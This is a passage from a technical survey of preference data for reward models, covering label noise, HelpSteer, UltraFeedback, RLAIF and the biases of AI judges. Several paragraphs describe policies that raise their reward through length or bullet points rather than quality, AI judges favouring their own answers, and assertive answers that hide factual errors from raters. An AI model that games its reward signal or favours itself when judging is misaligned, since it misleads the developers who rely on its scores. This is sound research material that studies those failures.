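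There are a few possible reasons. At error rates below 30%, all three kinds of error did little harm, so a difference between them would have been hard to detect. Near 50%, errors were so common that many of the clearest pairs must have been mislabelled too. The win rate also counts a narrow win the same as a wide one, so it may have hidden differences in how much the answers improved.

The kind of error mattered much more when the researchers tried to remove the errors. Discarding pairs with a small difference in gold score improved the policy when errors were concentrated on close pairs. A moderately strict filter worked well even though it removed more than half the data. Filtering did not help with uniform random flips, because clear pairs were as likely to be wrong as close ones. The strictest filter made the policy worse in every case because it left too little data. In practice, developers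 have no gold scores, so they would have to use an imperfect estimate of the difference in quality.

### Confident answers and hidden mistakes

In all these simulations, errors are independent, but real annotators can make the same mistake on the same kind of answer. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) found this in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* when they varied the tone of answers. They gave language models hidden instructions to answer cautiously, assertively, or in simple or complex language. One group of crowdworkers rated the answers' quality, and another, who were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, checked them for errors.

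Hosking and colleagues also checked 300 answers themselves. The table leaves out answers that refused the request.

| Tone | Answers in which crowdworkers found a factual error | Answers in which the researchers found one |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most factual errors in the assertive answers, while the crowdworkers found the fewest in them. The cautious answers had fewer errors partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers checked only about 60 answers for each tone and knew what they were testing, so their exact percentages are uncertain. But the difference between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large to be due to chance.

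These crowdworkers were not especially careless. In an earlier part of the study with a similar setup, annotators almost always noticed when the researchers had swapped in an answer to a different prompt. They also agreed fairly well with each other about factual errors.

An invented example shows why such errors do more damage than random ones. Suppose that 20% of pairs contain a confident false answer and a cautious true one, and that annotators choose the false answer 70% of the time. On the other 80% of pairs, they are right 90% of the time, so 22% of all labels are wrong. If those errors were spread evenly, a reward model with enough data would still order every pair correctly, but with the shared bias it learns the wrong order for a fifth of them.

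The biased reward model would also score higher in a test that used the same annotators' labels, matching 86% of them, compared with 78% for the reward model trained on evenly spread errors. But it would choose the truly better answer in only 80% of the pairs, while the other reward model would choose it in all of them.

Hosking and colleagues found a strong correlation (0.68) between how assertive an answer seemed and how good it seemed. This could mean that assertiveness makes an answer seem better, or that good answers sound more assertive. The researchers also found that the chat version of Llama 2 was more assertive than other models whose answers annotators rated equally good. They suggest that training on human preferences may have caused this, but they call the evidence preliminary because the models differed in other ways.

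### The choice of dataset and the choice of algorithm

Comparing real datasets can show how much the choice of dataset matters, but it can't isolate the effect of labelling errors, because the datasets also differ in their prompts and answers. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train the same 13-billion-parameter language model separately on each of fourteen datasets, and tested the results on eleven benchmarks. The model's average score was 56.8 before this training, and afterwards ranged from 51.5 with votes from a chatbot arena to 61.0 with UltraFeedback.

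The arena data did badly mainly because the safety score fell from 91.8 to 58.1. Ivison and colleagues suspect that the arena's volunteers preferred more toxic answers. Without the two arena datasets, the averages still ranged from 56.2 to 61.0.

The choice of algorithm mattered less. The researchers tested DPO against PPO on five datasets, using at most 60,908 comparisons from each dataset. PPO was better by 0.7 points on average, and by 1.2 points on both UltraFeedback and one of the arena datasets.

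Larger datasets did not reliably work better. Half a million comparisons based on Reddit votes raised the average only to 56.9, while 9,270 from NVIDIA's HelpSteer raised it to 58.0. Anthropic's dataset, seventeen times as large as HelpSteer, raised it to 58.1. When the researchers tested different parts of UltraFeedback, how annotators had judged the answers seemed to matter more than the quality of the language models that had written them.

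Ivison and colleagues then tried to improve the reward model by making it larger or training it on a mixture of six datasets instead of only UltraFeedback. They kept the policy's training otherwise the same.

| Reward model | RewardBench | Gain from best-of-16 | Policy average after PPO | Policy's maths score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion parameters, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 5.8 | 62.2 | 53.0 |
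| 13 billion parameters, mixture | 79.8 | 7.3 | 61.6 | 51.0 |
| 70 billion parameters, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 10.3 | 62.8 | 58.0 |
| 70 billion parameters, mixture | 73.9 | 9.5 | 61.8 | 51.5 |

Training the smaller reward model on the mixture raised its RewardBench score by almost 19 points, but the policy became slightly worse. Only the 70-billion-parameter model trained on UltraFeedback improved the policy's average score, mostly through better answers to school-level maths problems. It was also the best reward model for best-of-16 sampling, although it scored lower on RewardBench than the smaller model trained on the mixture.

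### Why accuracy is not enough

Accuracy only measures whether a reward model ranks answers correctly, which is enough for best-of-N sampling. In *RM-Bench* (2024), another benchmark for reward models, the reward models with higher scores were better at choosing among a language model's answers to coding and maths problems.

Reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) focuses on reward variance, the average squared distance between a score and the mean score, taken over the answers the policy writes. It is low when the reward model gives nearly the same score to all the answers the policy is likely to write.

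Suppose a policy has three possible answers to the question of why the sky is blue, and two reward models score them.

| Answer | Chance that the policy writes it | Score from reward model A | Score from reward model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sky reflects the sea | 49.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Air scatters blue light | 49.5% | 0.01 | 1 |
| Air scatters blue light, with a full explanation | 1% | 1 | 0.5 |

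If the full explanation is the best answer, model A orders all three pairs correctly and model B gets one wrong. But model B's reward variance is about 25 times as high.

Reinforcement learning makes an answer less likely when it scores below the policy's average, in proportion to the difference. The answer about the sea scores 0.015 below the average with model A and 0.5 below it with model B, so model B, the less accurate reward model, pushes the policy away from this false answer about 33 times as strongly. With enough training, model A would lead the policy to the full explanation, while model B would leave it with the shorter one. But developers have limited time and computing power, so model B may produce the better policy.

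Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed to raise the reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as the reward variance to the power of −1/3. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times as long. They also proved that a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower at improving true quality than one that gets almost every pair wrong. The second proof assumes that every possible answer has its own adjustable parameter, which is not true of a real language model. But in experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, they also found that accuracy alone did not determine how well training went. In some cases, a reward model with higher variance led to a better policy than the true reward.

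Random labelling errors can also affect a policy by reducing reward variance. Flipping 30% of the labels in the earlier example reduced the score gap from 2.2 to 0.66, which would reduce the variance by about 90%. Developers can restore the variance by rescaling the scores, as Razin and colleagues did when comparing reward models. But rescaling also magnifies any mistakes in the scores, so it can't replace the lost information.

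A reward model's rewards can have high variance for one policy and low variance for another, so a benchmark that ignores the policy can't show which reward model is best for that policy. *RewardBench 2* (2025) tests how well its scores predict the results of training. Four reward models built from the same family of language models as the policy scored between 60.0 and 68.7 on the benchmark. The policies trained with them using PPO scored between 59.5 and 60.4, and the highest-scoring reward model did not produce the best policy.

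Other reward models came from a different model family than the policy or were trained on different kinds of prompts. They did well on the benchmark and in best-of-N sampling, but PPO training with them produced worse policies. A developer who downloads the top reward model in a public ranking may therefore get a worse policy than one who trains a lower-scoring reward model from their own language model, on prompts like those used to train the policy.

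## HelpSteer: small datasets annotated with care

The chip maker NVIDIA released its first HelpSteer dataset in 2023, having paid one annotator to rate each answer. In Ivison and colleagues' comparison, this dataset produced almost as good a policy as Anthropic's much larger one. NVIDIA kept the next version about as small but spent more on each label. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes this version, which has 10,681 prompts with two answers each. In June 2024, a reward model trained on it had the highest score on RewardBench.

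NVIDIA used human annotators partly for legal reasons. GPT-4 had already labelled several public datasets, but OpenAI's terms forbid using its models' outputs to build competing models. HelpSteer2's licence allows commercial use.

### At least three annotators for every answer

Over 95% of the prompts came from ShareGPT, a site where people share their ChatGPT conversations. The researchers sorted the prompts into about 1,000 topics, sampled evenly from each, and gave extra weight to the most complex prompts. They removed prompts that involved code or languages other than English because they didn't expect their roughly 1,000 American annotators to judge these well.

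Annotators rated each answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Three people rated every answer, and two more joined if the helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points. The researchers kept the three closest sets of ratings. Scale AI, which supplied the annotators, reviewed every annotation at least twice and removed the work of people who consistently disagreed with others. Finally, the researchers dropped the pairs on which helpfulness ratings still differed by more than two points, about 10% of the total.

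They measured agreement with quadratic-weighted Cohen's kappa. This is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared difference between two annotators' ratings to the average expected by chance. Unrelated ratings give 0 and identical ones give 1.

| Stage | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early ratings | 0.465 | 0.472 | 0.169 | 0.293 | 0.342 |
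| After better instructions and checks | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.387 | 0.416 | 0.536 |
| After the final filter | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.548 |

Some of this rise comes from the filtering itself, so the final kappa overstates how reliable the annotators were. If five people chose between two answers by tossing coins, at least three would get the same result, and keeping the three most similar votes would give perfect agreement from labels that contain no information. The effect was smaller in HelpSteer2 because its answers had 3.41 annotators on average, which means at most about a fifth of them can have had five.

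The dataset also took more labelling than the number of pairs suggests. About 64,000 sets of ratings remain for the 21,362 answers, and Wang and colleagues say that about half of all annotations were excluded. Annotators must therefore have produced roughly 128,000 sets, enough to rate both answers in 64,000 pairs once. NVIDIA did not publish a test of whether that larger dataset would have been better.

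What the researchers did test was the same language model, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, on four datasets.

| Training data | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 88.8 |
| Open Assistant, a dataset made by volunteers | 79.1 |
| Anthropic's comparisons | 73.9 |
| The first HelpSteer | 66.1 |

The strong base model can't explain these differences, because it was the same each time. Careful labels may explain part of them, but HelpSteer2's answers also came from newer models and were on average three times as long as those in the first HelpSteer. The researchers also chose the training settings for HelpSteer2 and reused them for the other datasets.

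### Ratings against comparisons

The annotators had also compared the two answers in each pair directly, and NVIDIA published these judgements in October 2024. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin et al., 2024) used them to test whether ratings or comparisons train a better reward model. Other datasets were unsuitable for this test because they had only one kind of label, or different prompts and answers for each kind.

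After rating both answers, annotators said which was "slightly better", "better" or "much better", and wrote a short justification. They could not call a tie, but they could reject both answers as invalid. The researchers turned each choice into a number from −3 to 3, averaged the three most similar numbers, and rounded the result. They dropped the pair if those three numbers spanned more than two points. For example, if four annotators gave −3, −1, 2 and 3, the closest three would be −1, 2 and 3, which span four points, so the pair would be dropped.

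This rule removed 10% of the pairs. The researchers also removed the 22% with a rounded average of zero, which left 7,118. Kappa rose from 0.489 for the raw choices to 0.843 after the first filter and 0.878 after the second. Annotators probably disagreed on some of the discarded pairs because their tastes differ, so a reward model trained on the rest can't learn which choices its users would disagree on.

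Filtering seemed to improve the reward model. It scored 93.7 on RewardBench with the filtered data and 92.7 when the researchers put back the pairs with wide disagreement. When they also averaged all the annotations instead of the closest three, it scored 92.3. In OpenAI's summarisation project, by contrast, removing weak labels had generally made the reward model less accurate. Most of OpenAI's comparisons had only one label, so removing it meant losing the comparison, while NVIDIA could often drop an outlying label and keep the pair. Some of the 1.4-point gain may also be due to chance, since it is small and RewardBench has only 2,985 questions.

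To use the strength of a preference, the researchers multiplied the ordinary loss by m, which is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better":

loss = −m log σ(r_w − r_l)

This has the same effect as including a "much better" pair three times. Llama 2's margin instead requires a wide gap between the scores. If the preferred answer already scores 3 points higher, a margin of 3 still pushes the scores apart with a slope of 0.5. With the weighted loss, the slope is only 0.14, so training can focus on pairs the model still gets wrong.

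| What the reward model learned from | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Ratings of all five attributes | 92.4 |
| Ratings of helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, without their strength | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, with strength as a margin | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, with strength as a weight | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then weighted comparisons | 93.7 |

Ratings and comparisons worked about equally well, provided the loss used the strength of each preference well. Training on both worked best, probably because they contain different information. In 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, annotators still consistently preferred one answer. When the researchers derived comparisons from the ratings instead of using the annotators' own, the second stage of training brought no improvement.

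### How much a label can contain

A label that records only a win or a loss carries at most one bit of information. A choice among six grades can carry up to 2.6 bits, and ratings of five attributes on a five-point scale can carry up to 11.6 bits per answer. An annotator who has already read both answers can add these details with fairly little extra effort, so a developer might benefit more from richer labels than from more pairs.

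But much of the extra information may be redundant. In HelpSteer2, the correlation between helpfulness and correctness ratings was 0.94, and a reward model trained on ratings of all five attributes was slightly worse than one trained on helpfulness ratings alone.

The written justifications were even less useful. A model trained to write a justification before naming the better answer scored 88.1 on RewardBench, while one trained only to name the better answer scored 90.0. The justifications were free-form and the dataset was small, so more structured explanations might have worked better.

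### The records of October 2024

The researchers raised the best reward model's RewardBench score from 93.7 to 94.1 by extrapolation. They measured how the network's weights changed between the rating stage and the comparison stage, then moved them about one and a half times as far in the same direction. On 1 October 2024, 94.1 was the highest score among more than 140 reward models on RewardBench, 0.3 points ahead of the next.

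They then used the reward model to train Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, Meta's chat model, with REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement-learning algorithm than PPO. The chat model's score on Arena Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult prompts from users, rose from 55.7 to 85.0, the highest at the time. To score a model, a version of GPT-4 compares its answers with those of an older version of GPT-4.

With PPO, the same reward model and prompts gave a score of only 58.6, so good preference data was not enough to produce the record. The REINFORCE policy's answers were about 27% longer than the original model's. The policy's scores on tests of general knowledge and school-level maths hardly changed, and its coding score rose by three points. Much of the gain on Arena Hard may therefore have come from how the policy presented its answers. Length alone is unlikely to explain the gain, because the policy also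 improved greatly on a test that corrects for length.

### Specialists in science, code and languages

HelpSteer2 was only in English and left out code. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) included both code and other languages in its 40,476 comparisons: 18,638 on general tasks, 4,918 on science and mathematics, 8,857 on code, and 8,063 in thirteen languages other than English. The prompts and answers came from a companion dataset, *HelpSteer3* (2025), for which some people wrote feedback on answers and others edited the answers to follow that feedback.

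More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions took part. Science annotators needed a relevant degree, code annotators needed software engineering experience, and annotators for other languages had to be fluent in them. They could search the internet but not use language models. The rules for multiple labels and outliers were almost the same as before, and kappa after filtering was 0.890.

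The paper reports 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, which tests whether a model can tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The previous best published results were 70.1% and 64.3%. But the two new scores came from different reward models, and neither used the whole dataset. Both models started from Llama 3.3 70B, which is newer than the model used in 2024, so training it on the older data gives a fairer measure of the benefit of the added breadth.

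| Training data, all on Llama 3.3 70B | RM-Bench | Hard part of RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 77.3 | 64.5 | 68.6 |
| All of HelpSteer3-Preference | 78.5 | 71.9 | 68.9 |
| General, science and code | 79.9 | 71.1 | 73.7 |
| Other languages only | 82.4 | 80.0 | 69.4 |

More than four times as much data, from a much wider range of tasks, raised the overall scores by only 1.2 and 0.3 points. Scores in some categories changed much more, in both directions. On RM-Bench, accuracy rose from 74.1% to 82.7% on maths but fell from 77.6% to 73.6% on chat. On JudgeBench's coding questions, it rose from 54.8% to 71.4%.

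The reward model trained on the 8,063 comparisons in other languages did best on RM-Bench, even though that benchmark tests English answers. In the benchmark's hard part, the worse answer is longer or more heavily formatted than the better one. When the researchers replaced a short wrong answer with a long one, accuracy fell from 84.6% to 59.8% for the reward model trained on the English subsets, but only from 84.7% to 78.3% for the multilingual one. The English model evidently learned to prefer longer answers despite the strong agreement between specialists.

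Specialist labels also did not always improve scores in the specialists' own subject. A reward model trained only on the code comparisons was less accurate on the coding questions in both benchmarks than one trained only on the science comparisons. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because they asked annotators to consider comments and coding style, while the benchmarks count only whether the code works. The lower accuracy may therefore not mean that the labels were poor.

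The English data looks better when judged by the trained policies. Starting from an Arena Hard score of 62.4, a policy trained with the English reward model reached 87.0, while one trained with the multilingual reward model reached 69.8. A policy trained with the older reward model from October 2024 reached 80.7. The multilingual reward model had the best RM-Bench score but produced the weakest of the three policies, although each policy trained on different prompts. The improvement from 80.7 to 87.0 may come from the broader data, the newer base model, or both.

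Reward models that write a critique before giving a score made better use of the mixed data. Training them on HelpSteer3-Preference instead of the older data raised their accuracy from 81.7% to 82.7% on RM-Bench and from 72.0% to 75.1% on JudgeBench. They may be better at applying different standards to different tasks, but each judgement takes more than a hundred times as much computation, which is a drawback for reinforcement learning.

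### Three thousand examples, labelled by whom?

NVIDIA's attempt to train on human explanations failed, but a later project had more success with explanations written by an AI model. In *CDRRM*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) derived a short list of criteria from the differences between a preferred and a rejected answer. They had a large language model, Qwen3-235B, examine both answers, support each observation with quotations, and then summarise the differences that mattered as criteria. They kept a list only if the model, using it, chose the answer that the original label favoured.

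They used 3,000 of these examples to train an 8-billion-parameter model to write criteria for new pairs. In one test, the prompt asked for an executive summary of a company's website. One answer was a complete sentence, and the other was a long, heavily formatted report that broke off. An untuned 8-billion-parameter judge preferred the report when it had no criteria. The method, using criteria that required a complete answer and no unrequested headings, picked the one-sentence answer.

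Across three benchmarks, the untuned judge's average accuracy rose from 76.4% to 85.8% when it received these criteria. Training the judge on another 3,000 examples raised it to 87.0%. Accuracy levelled off after about 3,000 examples, although the researchers tried up to 20,000. Training the model that writes the criteria on 1,000 examples led to an average of 85.6%, and using 12,000 raised that to only 86.0%.

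Qwen3-235B, not people, wrote the criteria and the judge's explanations, so the smaller models were learning to imitate a model about thirty times their size. These results are therefore weaker support for small, careful datasets than they appear.

Most of the underlying preference labels were not human either. Liu and colleagues took their pairs from a collection that *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) assembled from existing datasets. For many general prompts, GPT-4's scores determined which answer counted as better. For science and medicine, several language models wrote answers and two existing reward models ranked them. Programs checked whether answers followed precise instructions. Some pairs, from NVIDIA's HelpSteer data, had human labels.

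The 3,000 examples therefore depend on a lot of earlier training data, including the comparisons that trained those reward models. The plateau shows that a small model can learn this way of judging from few examples supplied by a larger model, but not how many human judgements a developer would need to start from scratch. CDRRM also reports no results for policies trained with its judge.

### Does small, careful data suffice?

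All these projects owe much of their success to strong base models. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct scored 84.0 on RewardBench when asked which answer was better, before any training on HelpSteer2. A few thousand comparisons may be enough to adapt judgement that a model already has, but a weaker model might need many more. Trained on the same HelpSteer2 data, NVIDIA's own 340-billion-parameter model reached 92.0, compared with 88.8 for Llama 3 70B.

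Part of the success also depended on the benchmark. The reward model that scored 94.1 on RewardBench scored 70.7 on RM-Bench, and only 48.0 on the hard part of RM-Bench, where guessing would give 50. The researchers tested several versions from each training run on RewardBench and reported the best, which makes the RewardBench scores somewhat too high. Some HelpSteer2 prompts also overlapped with RewardBench, but removing them lowered the score only from 93.7 to 93.3.

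RewardBench also put the human data at a disadvantage because GPT-4 had decided which answer was correct on some of its harder chat questions. NVIDIA's reward model did much worse on these questions than a rival whose training data included GPT-4's judgements, but the two were within about two points of each other where people had supplied the correct answers. High scores on RewardBench only weakly predict high scores on other benchmarks.

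The case for small datasets is strongest for general conversation in English, with a capable base model and several labels per pair. In that setting, 10,000 good pairs beat more than 100,000 poor ones by a wide margin. The HelpSteer experiments compare NVIDIA's dataset with other people's data, or with its own data before filtering, but not with a larger dataset that has one label per pair and cost the same to collect. They therefore don't show that collecting several labels per pair is the better use of the money.

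### Why so few outsiders can check

Lambert describes HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference as the largest recent human preference datasets released for models, but as of 2026 no open model comes with both its human preference data and its collection methods. NVIDIA published its comparisons and annotation guidelines, but the policies it trained with them started as Meta's chat models. Meta had already trained those models on its own preference data and published few details, so outsiders can't trace the finished policies back to all the human judgements behind them.

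According to Lambert, many new teams skip human data because it is so costly and complicated to collect, and instead use AI labels or reward models that others have trained.

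## UltraFeedback and its successors: comparisons labelled by AI models

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built *UltraFeedback* by having GPT-4, rather than paid annotators, label 340,025 comparisons, nearly three times as many as Anthropic's helpfulness dataset contains. Ivison and colleagues trained a policy on each of fourteen datasets, and UltraFeedback gave the best results, ahead of several datasets with human labels.

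*Constitutional AI* (2022) had already shown that AI labels could work. Researchers at Anthropic wrote a short list of principles, the constitution, and a language model used it to judge which answers were less harmful. Training the assistant required no human labels about harm, though people still judged helpfulness. The researchers wanted to eliminate the evasive replies that their earlier training had produced, and to change the objective without collecting new human labels each time.

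### How GPT-4 rated the answers

Cui and colleagues collected about 256,000 answers to 63,967 prompts from six public datasets. Four models, drawn at random from a pool of seventeen, answered each prompt. The pool ranged from GPT-4 to small open models and included several sizes of the same model, such as Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Different sizes of a model write in a similar style but differ in quality, which makes it harder for a reward model to learn that one style is always better. The researchers also gave each model a randomly chosen principle to follow, such as being honest about what it didn't know.

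GPT-4 rated every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The researchers wrote a description of each grade. GPT-4 saw all four answers to a prompt at once, so that it would apply the same standard to each. It had to give a reason for every rating.

Each answer's score was the average of its four ratings. If GPT-4 gave the answer about scattered light 5, 5, 4 and 4 (an average of 4.5) and the answer about the reflected sea 5, 1, 2 and 3 (2.75), the first would be the preferred answer in the pair. Four answers make six pairs, so the prompts could have produced about 384,000 comparisons. The final number was 11% lower, presumably because the researchers left out ties.

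GPT-4 also gave each answer a written critique and a single overall rating. Training a reward model on these overall ratings instead of the averaged aspect ratings lowered its average accuracy on four datasets of human preferences from 71.0% to 69.9%. The averaged ratings may have worked better because they covered separate aspects, or because GPT-4 saw the answers side by side when giving them but one at a time when giving the overall ratings.

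### What human comparisons added

A 13-billion-parameter reward model trained only on UltraFeedback matched people's choices 66.8% of the time on those four datasets. Cui and colleagues then added about 410,000 comparisons from three of the four, all based on human judgements. Accuracy on these three rose by four to seven percentage points. On the fourth, OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons, it rose only from 65.1% to 65.2%.

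The human comparisons more than doubled the training set, but they seem to have helped mainly with predicting the choices of the people who made them. The choices of WebGPT's annotators may also be hard to predict, in which case no dataset would have raised accuracy much.

Using the reward model to pick the best of sixteen answers raised a chat model's win rate against an older OpenAI model to 91.5%, from 76.5% with single answers. But GPT-4 both labelled the training data and judged these comparisons. If GPT-4 favours a certain kind of answer, the reward model learns to favour it too, and the answers it picks then score well for that reason.

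### The same pairs with human and AI labels

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) at Google isolated the effect of the labels (RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback). They had a large language model, PaLM 2 L, relabel pairs that humans had already compared. They then trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, and used each to train a small version of PaLM 2.

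People judged the finished policies. The figures in brackets are estimates of what the result would have been if both policies had written answers of the same length.

| Comparison | Summaries of Reddit posts | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI-label policy preferred to the starting model | 71% (59%) | 63% (61%) |
| Human-label policy preferred to the starting model | 73% (61%) | 64% (61%) |
| AI-label policy preferred to the human-label policy | 50% (47%) | 52% (50%) |

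On a third task, replying safely to risky requests, people rated as harmless 64% of the starting model's answers, 76% of those from the policy trained on human labels, and 88% of those from the policy trained on AI labels.

The human labels for both dialogue tasks came from Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers, who agreed with the researchers only about 63% of the time, so matching those labels is a fairly easy test. The summaries are a harder test because OpenAI supervised those annotators closely, and the AI labels did about as well as the human ones there too.

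The reward models trained on human labels predicted human choices better than those trained on AI labels on all three tasks. Their accuracy was 79.3% against 74.2% on summaries, and 76.0% against 67.8% on helpful dialogue. Yet the policies trained with the two kinds of reward model were about equally good, which is more evidence that benchmark accuracy is a poor guide to a reward model's usefulness. Part of the accuracy gap may also be due to the test, since the held-out labels came from the same annotators as the human training labels.

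Small changes in the AI judge's instructions also mattered. Lee and colleagues compared a one-line request to pick the better summary with a longer prompt containing a detailed explanation of what makes a summary good and a request to reason before choosing. The longer prompt raised the judge's agreement with human labels from 76.1% to 78.0%. The reward model trained on the resulting labels was less accurate, at 74.2% instead of 77.9%, but people preferred summaries from the policy trained with it 59% of the time. Only one pair of policies was compared, so the result may not generalise.

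The researchers also trained a policy without a reward model, by having a small PaLM 2 judge score each answer from 1 to 10 during training. In 60% of comparisons, people preferred this policy's summaries to those of a policy whose reward model had learned from the same judge's labels. A reward model adds its own errors to the judge's, and it becomes outdated as the policy changes. But without one, the judge has to score every answer the policy writes, which takes a lot of compute if the judge is large.

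Lambert describes how AI feedback has since spread beyond preference labels. More recently, models have been used to score answers against a written rubric, which extends reinforcement learning to tasks whose answers a program can't check.

### Cheaper than people, and more consistent

Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label for a summary cost $0.06, compared with $0.67 for a human one. The estimate uses 2023 prices, leaves out the cost of training annotators, and allows for the AI judge reading each pair twice, once in each order. A developer could therefore buy eleven AI labels for the price of one human label. But according to Aouad and colleagues' formula, going from 10,000 comparisons to 110,000 raises the ceiling on quality by only about 12%, so it may be better to save the money than to buy more labels.

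An AI judge also applies its instructions the same way across 300,000 pairs, whereas hurried human annotators get tired, misread answers and leave for other jobs. With its randomness turned off, a language model gives essentially the same label whenever it receives the same input.

An AI judge may give a different label if the two answers swap places. Lee and colleagues showed each pair to three sizes of PaLM 2 in both orders. They counted how often a model chose the same position both times, which meant it had switched to the other answer.

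| Judge | Agreement with human labels | Pairs on which it chose the same position twice |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 L (large) | 78.0% | 18% |
| PaLM 2 S (small) | 73.8% | 21% |
| PaLM 2 XS (extra small) | 62.7% | 56% |

In these cases, the large judge nearly always chose the response shown first, while the two smaller ones chose the response shown second. The agreement rates come from pairs on which human annotators were confident, so 78% isn't directly comparable with the 73% to 77% agreement between people in OpenAI's summarisation project.

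Position bias does less damage than its size suggests. The reward model scores each answer separately, with no information about the order in which the judge saw them, so it can't learn to prefer answers shown first. If the order is random, the bias acts like random label noise. If the smallest judge had seen each pair only once, position would have decided 56% of its labels, and about half of those would have been wrong.

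Lee and colleagues reduced this noise by showing the judge each pair of answers in both orders and averaging its probabilities. When the two judgements conflicted, the average was close to 50%, so training pulled the answers' scores together rather than favouring the wrong one. With averaging, even the smallest judge's labels produced a policy that people preferred to the starting model 68% of the time, or 59% after correcting for length. The large judge's policy also reached 59% after correcting for length.

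Lee and colleagues had PaLM 2 L write several different explanations for each pair and averaged the verdicts, but agreement with people fell below 78.0%, and sixteen explanations were no better than four. Repeated answers from one model evidently contain mostly the same mistakes.

### Errors that all lean the same way

A reward model can learn a judge's preference for length or style because both are visible in the answers. Suppose GPT-4 adds 0.3 to the average rating of any answer in bullet points. This changes the label only when the plain answer is better by less than 0.3, so most labels stay correct. But every label it changes switches to the bulleted answer, and a large dataset lets the reward model learn this preference precisely. The policy can then raise its reward on almost any prompt by using bullet points.

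If bullet points raise a response's ratings on all four aspects, averaging those ratings doesn't remove the error. Careful wording of the instructions doesn't remove it either, unless someone has noticed the problem. With forty human annotators, part of the effect would cancel out because some would like bullet points and others would find them irritating, but UltraFeedback has only one judge.

Several measurements suggest that AI judges have biases of this kind. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, summaries averaged 164 characters from the policy trained on AI labels, 161 from the one trained on human labels, and 132 from the starting model. The AI judge apparently favoured length about as much as people did, although the longer summaries may also have been better.

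Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, tested the effect of length more directly. They took 23 answers containing a list and added a reworded copy of the list to each, making the answers longer without adding information. GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude preferred the padded answer 91% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-4. A stronger judge can therefore be much less vulnerable to length bias, at least when the padding is this crude.

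The same researchers looked for signs that models favour their own answers. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10% higher than human judges did, and Claude gave itself one about 25% higher. Both also favoured some other models, though, and the researchers thought the data too limited to settle the question. This matters for UltraFeedback because GPT-4 rated answers from seventeen models, including itself. OpenAI's models received the highest ratings on every aspect. Those ratings may be accurate, since the models were probably the strongest in the pool, but the ratings alone can't separate quality from a preference for a familiar style.

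A second AI judge may not expose a bias that it shares with the first. Cui and colleagues had GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet and three students judge the same 266 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair from a policy trained with UltraFeedback and the other from an OpenAI model. The table shows how often each preferred the policy's answer.

| Set of prompts | Majority of students | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Sonnet |
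|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 78.5% | 83.9% | 95.1% |
| Evol-Instruct | 68.1% | 57.1% | 59.6% |
| UltraChat | 46.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |

GPT-4 and the students gave similar averages across the three sets (67.3% and 64.3%), but on each set both AI judges differed from the students in the same direction. On UltraChat, the students' result was below 50%, while both AI judges gave a clear win. The samples are small, and some of the difference arises because the students called more ties.

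GPT-4 recorded more losses for the policy than the students did on questions about mathematics, coding and logic. To check which was right, Cui and colleagues asked an expert to work out the correct answers. The expert's results closely matched the students' verdicts, so GPT-4 was probably wrong on this type of question.

On individual pairs, GPT-4 agreed with a student 59.7% of the time, slightly more than the students agreed with each other. (Ties counted as a third option, so random choices would agree 33% of the time.) By this measure GPT-4 was as good as another annotator, although agreement rates can't rule out a systematic bias.

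Lee and colleagues trained a reward model on a mix of human and AI labels, but the resulting policy was no better than one trained with human labels alone. Some later projects have given the AI judge relevant human-labelled examples before it decides, while others have weighted human and AI labels by how useful they prove to be.

### When a reward model disagrees with the labels

In *When Data Is the Algorithm* (November 2025), Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich and IBM checked the labels in five public preference datasets, including UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2. They scored both answers in every pair with an existing reward model of 8 billion parameters. In four of the five datasets, the preferred answer had the higher score in only 70% to 80% of pairs. The exception was a dataset of computer code.

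The 20% to 30% disagreement could come from errors in the labels, the reward model or both, so it doesn't show how many labels are wrong. Suppose the agreement rate is 75%. The labels could all be right and the reward model right 75% of the time, or the reward model could always be right and 75% of the labels right. If the two are equally reliable and their errors are independent, each is right about 85% of the time.

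Some of the disagreements probably have no right answer. Djuhera and colleagues note that both answers in an UltraFeedback pair sometimes have the same rating, so whoever built the pairs had to choose a winner arbitrarily. For HelpSteer2, they built the pairs themselves from annotators' average ratings, and the two answers' reward-model scores were often close.

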